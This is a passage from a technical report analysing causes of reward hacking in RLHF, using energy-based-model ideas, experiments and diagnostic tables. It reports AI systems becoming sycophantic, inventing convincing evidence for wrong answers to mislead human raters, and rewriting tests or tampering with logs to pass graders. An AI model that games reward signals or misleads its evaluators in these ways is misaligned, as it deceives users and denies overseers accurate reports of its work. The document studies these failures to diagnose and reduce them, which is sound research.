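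Comparisons limit how far the penalty lowers the scores of good answers that annotators have already seen. Suppose annotators prefer a good answer to a typical one 73% of the time, so it should score 1 point higher. If the typical answer is the anchor, α is 0.1 and the good answer has half of the target's probability, the penalty reduces the lead to about 0.76 points. If an equally good answer appears in no comparison, nothing offsets the penalty, so its score keeps falling unless parameters shared with other answers prevent it. A strong penalty would therefore make the policy imitate the responses that annotators have already chosen.

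Experiments on image models show a similar tradeoff. In *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) asked whether a model can learn every handwritten digit and nothing else. They trained 187 autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on the MNIST digits. They then tested the models on new digits and on handwritten mathematical symbols, counting an image as learned if the model could reconstruct it accurately.

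| Model | Digits reconstructed | Symbols reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| First to keep nearly all digits | 99.5% | About 30% |
| Best compromise | 95% | About 10% |
| First to reject nearly all symbols | About 60% | 5% |

None of the models removed all the spurious symbols while keeping all the digits. The stricter models mostly lost unusual digits, which would correspond to good but unfamiliar answers. Kégl and colleagues suggest that spurious outputs share structure with the real data, so they may be a normal feature of these models rather than simple errors.

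They also caution that the result covers one family of models and needs confirmation on others. The figures depend on how accurate a reconstruction has to be, and the symbols represent only some of the spurious images a model could produce. The models were also not energy-based, and their training never used symbols as negative examples.

Another result from the same study suggests that labels can remove most of the tradeoff. To check that the symbols really differed from digits, Kégl and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of both, and it made errors on only 0.2% of test images. The classifier might still fail to reject other kinds of image, just as a reward model trained on one kind of hack may miss others.

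For reward models, this favours using the penalty's optimistic sign while annotators are available and its pessimistic sign in a final run. Optimism can show annotators unfamiliar responses, and their choices decide which ones to keep. In a final run, no more labels will arrive, so an undetected error would stay in the finished model. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

Developers can measure the tradeoff with two sets of responses kept out of training, one of good answers of a kind that the comparisons don't cover and one of bad answers found by search. A useful correction should lower the scores of the bad answers much more than those of the good ones. Kégl and colleagues recommend using several sets of control examples and hiding them from the people who build the model, so that the builders can't tune the model to pass one particular test.

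## Other explanations of reward hacking and how to tell them apart

Lowering the reward of bad responses helps only if someone can recognise them as bad and the reward comes from a model that new labels can change. If nobody recognises the bad responses, reward can rise while quality falls even when the comparisons cover every kind of response. And some rewards don't come from a trained model at all.

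### Biases learned from plentiful data

Suppose annotators always choose the answer with more correct facts, and that answer is also longer in 90% of comparisons. A reward model that scores answers only by length would predict 90% of the choices correctly, even though the annotators made no mistakes and the data include answers of every length. Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features" because they remain after training compresses many human criteria into one number.

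*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model built from StackExchange votes. The language model learned to write long answers of lower quality.

A learned bias comes from preference training, while a spurious region is one that training failed to remove. New comparisons of the policy's outputs should correct either problem, because padded answers would start losing to shorter answers with more facts. Training several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds should distinguish the two better. The models should all learn the same bias, but they may disagree about responses that no comparison covers.

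Raising β reduces both favoured traits and outputs from remote regions, but the change is much sharper for remote regions. If half of the reference policy's answers have a favoured trait worth 1 point, the trait appears in 88% of the optimal policy's answers at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 2. In the earlier gibberish example, where gibberish scores 26.3 points higher and requires a KL divergence of 4,096 nats from the reference policy, it goes from 1% to 99% of the output as β falls by about 0.2%.

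Removing one bias may not stop reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length penalty changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence but didn't reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Either the policies exploited something else, or length wasn't the main cause.

### Raters who prefer agreement

If annotators themselves prefer worse answers, an accurate reward model will learn that preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequences for prompts in which the user states a false belief. In this report's notation (their β is the inverse), the optimal policy changes the share of agreeing responses by

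Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where A is 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. The covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a reward 0.41 points higher. A policy that starts by agreeing half the time will agree 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. More labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise.

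A majority preference for agreement doesn't always have this effect, because the average reward gap depends on log odds. If agreement wins 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten correcting answers, but only 1% against the tenth, its reward is on average 0.09 points lower than theirs, and weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

To measure the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 of each for every prompt. Agreeing responses had higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and on the others it made agreement less common. The experiment shows how a reward gap changes behaviour, but it doesn't establish that annotators caused the gap. The theory linking the gap to annotators assumes unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted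 reward function, so the mechanism it describes doesn't depend on missing training data.

They also derive the smallest change to the optimal policy that stops agreement from rising, which amounts to subtracting r_B − r_G from the reward of every agreeing response. Here r_B and r_G are the effective rewards of agreeing and correcting responses in the crossover condition. In practice, this requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

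The best-known episode of this kind began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

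The update looked good in offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval was part of the problem, so more ratings of the same kind would probably have reinforced it. OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

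Annotators' preferences can also vary with the state they are in when they label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in this state as a separate source of bias that a reward model can learn, and proposes an audit to detect them.

### Raters whom the policy misleads

A policy might also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge a language model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

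The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
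| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. On the passage questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and fully tested programs, correctness rose and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

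In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result. They found that the reward models for the passage questions did not receive the passage, so the models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy received the passage cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

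Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer set-up but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't by itself explain the hacking in the original experiment.

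They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism mainly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. They also identify another cause of reward hacking. A reward model that isn't given the passage can't learn which answer is right, however many labelled responses developers add.

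### Selection on random error

An optimiser can overestimate its results even if the reward model has no systematic fault. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

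*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for cases where the options really do differ. If the options are scored on fresh data, the best-looking one's expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options. For 16 options, κ is about 1.77. With σ = 1 and h² = 0.5, the top-scoring option is expected to score 1.77 points above average, but its true value is expected to be only 0.88 points above average.

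In this example, selection still improves quality, though by less than it raises the scores. As in Gans's result for KL-regularised training, random error that is independent of quality can't push average quality below the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of responses above a reward threshold returns to its starting level, but no lower, as the threshold rises. The policy that collapsed to "Thought Process:" ended far below its starting quality, so independent random error can't explain that failure.

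The argument covers selection from a fixed set of responses, but a system that repeatedly edits its current solution can make it worse through noise alone if most edits are harmful. Suppose an edit lowers quality by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The edit will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to gain 0.53 points on average.

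Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull uncertain estimates toward prior expectations. If every score is equally uncertain, this shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same factor. Best-of-N would then make the same choices, and KL-regularised training would behave as if β were larger. The correction changes the ranking only if the developer knows which scores are less reliable.

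Bias in evaluation is easier to fix. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that even a highly accurate model can greatly overstate the value of a policy optimised against it. The paper avoids this bias by evaluating the policy on outcomes that the optimiser never saw. For a language model, developers could use new human judgements, provided the judges don't share the training raters' mistakes.

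### Graders that nobody trained

Some rewards come from a program or a game. Wen and colleagues mention the standard example of a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Gaps in preference data could not have caused this, because the boat was trained without preference data.

Their own programming experiment is a more recent case. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's judgements.

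After training, one incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of those in the dataset. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. Chandna and colleagues found that the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have contributed by encouraging dense code.

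The formula for π* applies to these rewards too, so a wrong program that passes both tests has low reward energy. But nobody fitted this energy to data, so the theory of negative samples does not explain its errors. The remedy is a better test. An agent that can access its working environment may also rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs, which Wang and colleagues classify as environment-level exploitation. In that case the developers also have to protect the grader.

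### Predictions and evidence

The table gives the expected effect of each change on an existing hack. The predictions are inferences from the mechanisms, and a real case may combine several causes.

| Cause | New labels on the policy's outputs | New seed for the reward model | Longer optimisation | Higher β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious region | Hack shrinks if raters recognise it | Hack often changes | Hack can appear suddenly | Hack shrinks, abruptly if remote |
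| Learned bias | Hack shrinks | Same hack | Hack grows from the start | Hack shrinks gradually |
| Rater error | Hack remains or grows | Same hack | Hack grows, and raters approve | Hack shrinks gradually |
| Independent random error | Overstatement shrinks | Different responses benefit | Overstatement grows, but quality stays at or above its starting level | Overstatement shrinks |
| Unlearned grader | No effect | No effect | Hack appears once the policy finds it | Hack shrinks if it was rare at first |

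Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the effect of new labels over four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using gold and proxy reward models as Gao and colleagues did. In each round, they used the gold model to label pairs of the previous policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new proxy and a new policy.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. This held even when the proxy learned only from the latest round's labels and had no more of them than in the first round, so part of the improvement came from which outputs were labeled rather than how many. Training on the labels from all four rounds worked best.

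Wolf and colleagues also found that, in every round, the proxy's reward distribution again diverged from the gold model's at high KL divergence. A spurious region would produce these results, but a learned bias should respond to new labels in the same way. Gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The experiment can't test rater error, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the final quality. The GPT-4o episode is closer to such a test, although it wasn't controlled.

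Comparisons of separately trained reward models give mixed evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models with different architectures rewarded agreement at similar rates, which fits a rater error or a shared learned bias. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that the scores from their summarisation reward models diverged more as the policy moved away from its starting point, which fits a spurious region.

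Growing disagreement between reward models isn't conclusive, however. If true quality and each model's independent error both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two models' scores is 0.5. If optimisation makes the responses more alike and halves the standard deviation of true quality, the correlation falls to 0.2 even though the errors haven't changed. Pure noise would still not explain why models with the same pretraining agreed more closely than models with different pretraining. Agreement can also mislead, because reward models trained from different seeds could all get the same spurious region from a shared pretrained network. A better test would use reward models from different model families.

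Raising β is the weakest test, because keeping the policy closer to its starting point reduces nearly every kind of hack. Developers can learn more by showing the hacked responses both to ordinary raters and to experts with plenty of time. If the ordinary raters approve and the experts don't, the error comes from the raters. If both groups reject the responses, the error comes from the reward model. Comparing reward models from different families can then help distinguish a learned bias from a spurious region.

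Wang and colleagues' broader account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, attributes reward hacking to the loss of information when a complex goal is reduced to a simple score, strong optimisation of that score, and mutual adaptation between policy and evaluator. They expect this adaptation to often leave shared blind spots in place, though Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that repeated adaptation can reduce blind spots when the labels are accurate. The hypothesis covers every row of the table, so it is useful for classifying cases but doesn't help much in predicting which remedy will work in a given case.

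### Limits of the comparison with energy-based models

Most of the evidence about failures in energy-based training comes from images, magnetic spins and small artificial datasets. Text is discrete, and changing one token can reverse the meaning of an answer. The edits a sampler can make determine which responses count as neighbours. A policy trained by reinforcement learning changes its parameters instead of editing a response, so it can move from one response to another without passing through every text in between.

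Unlike image EBMs, which usually start from random weights, reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so pretraining already affects how they score text outside the training comparisons. This may be why the reward models in the gibberish study scored random tokens so low.

A reward model's scores for unseen responses are also less arbitrary than the simple examples suggest, because the model computes every score from the same features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 4,096 as the number of features in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If those features stayed fixed, 4,096 weights would determine the reward of every possible response. A hundred thousand varied comparisons could determine nearly all of those weights, except along combinations of features on which the compared responses never differed. The remaining errors would come mostly from features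 that can't represent what people want, which is closer to a learned bias than to an uncorrected region. Training the whole network loosens this constraint, but nobody has measured by how much.

Whether a region has low energy depends on β and the reference policy as well as the reward model, so a claim that a reward model has a harmful low-energy region is incomplete without both. For example, the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found has negligible weight at β = 1 and outweighs ordinary responses only when β is below about 0.0014.

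### The unrelated "energy loss"

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, by Miao and colleagues, uses "energy" in a different sense. It defines the energy loss of a language model layer as the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs minus the same sum for its outputs, averaged over the tokens of a response. This measure involves neither a reward nor a probability distribution over responses.

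Miao and colleagues found that energy loss in the final layer rose during reinforcement learning in four language models, and rose most in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. They then lowered the reward for responses whose energy loss differed from that of the model before reinforcement learning. On prompts that tested helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama 3 8B model trained this way to those of one trained with ordinary PPO 76% of the time, preferred the PPO model's answers 7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%. Energy loss may help detect hacked responses, but it doesn't show whether a spurious region, a learned bias or a rater's mistake caused them.
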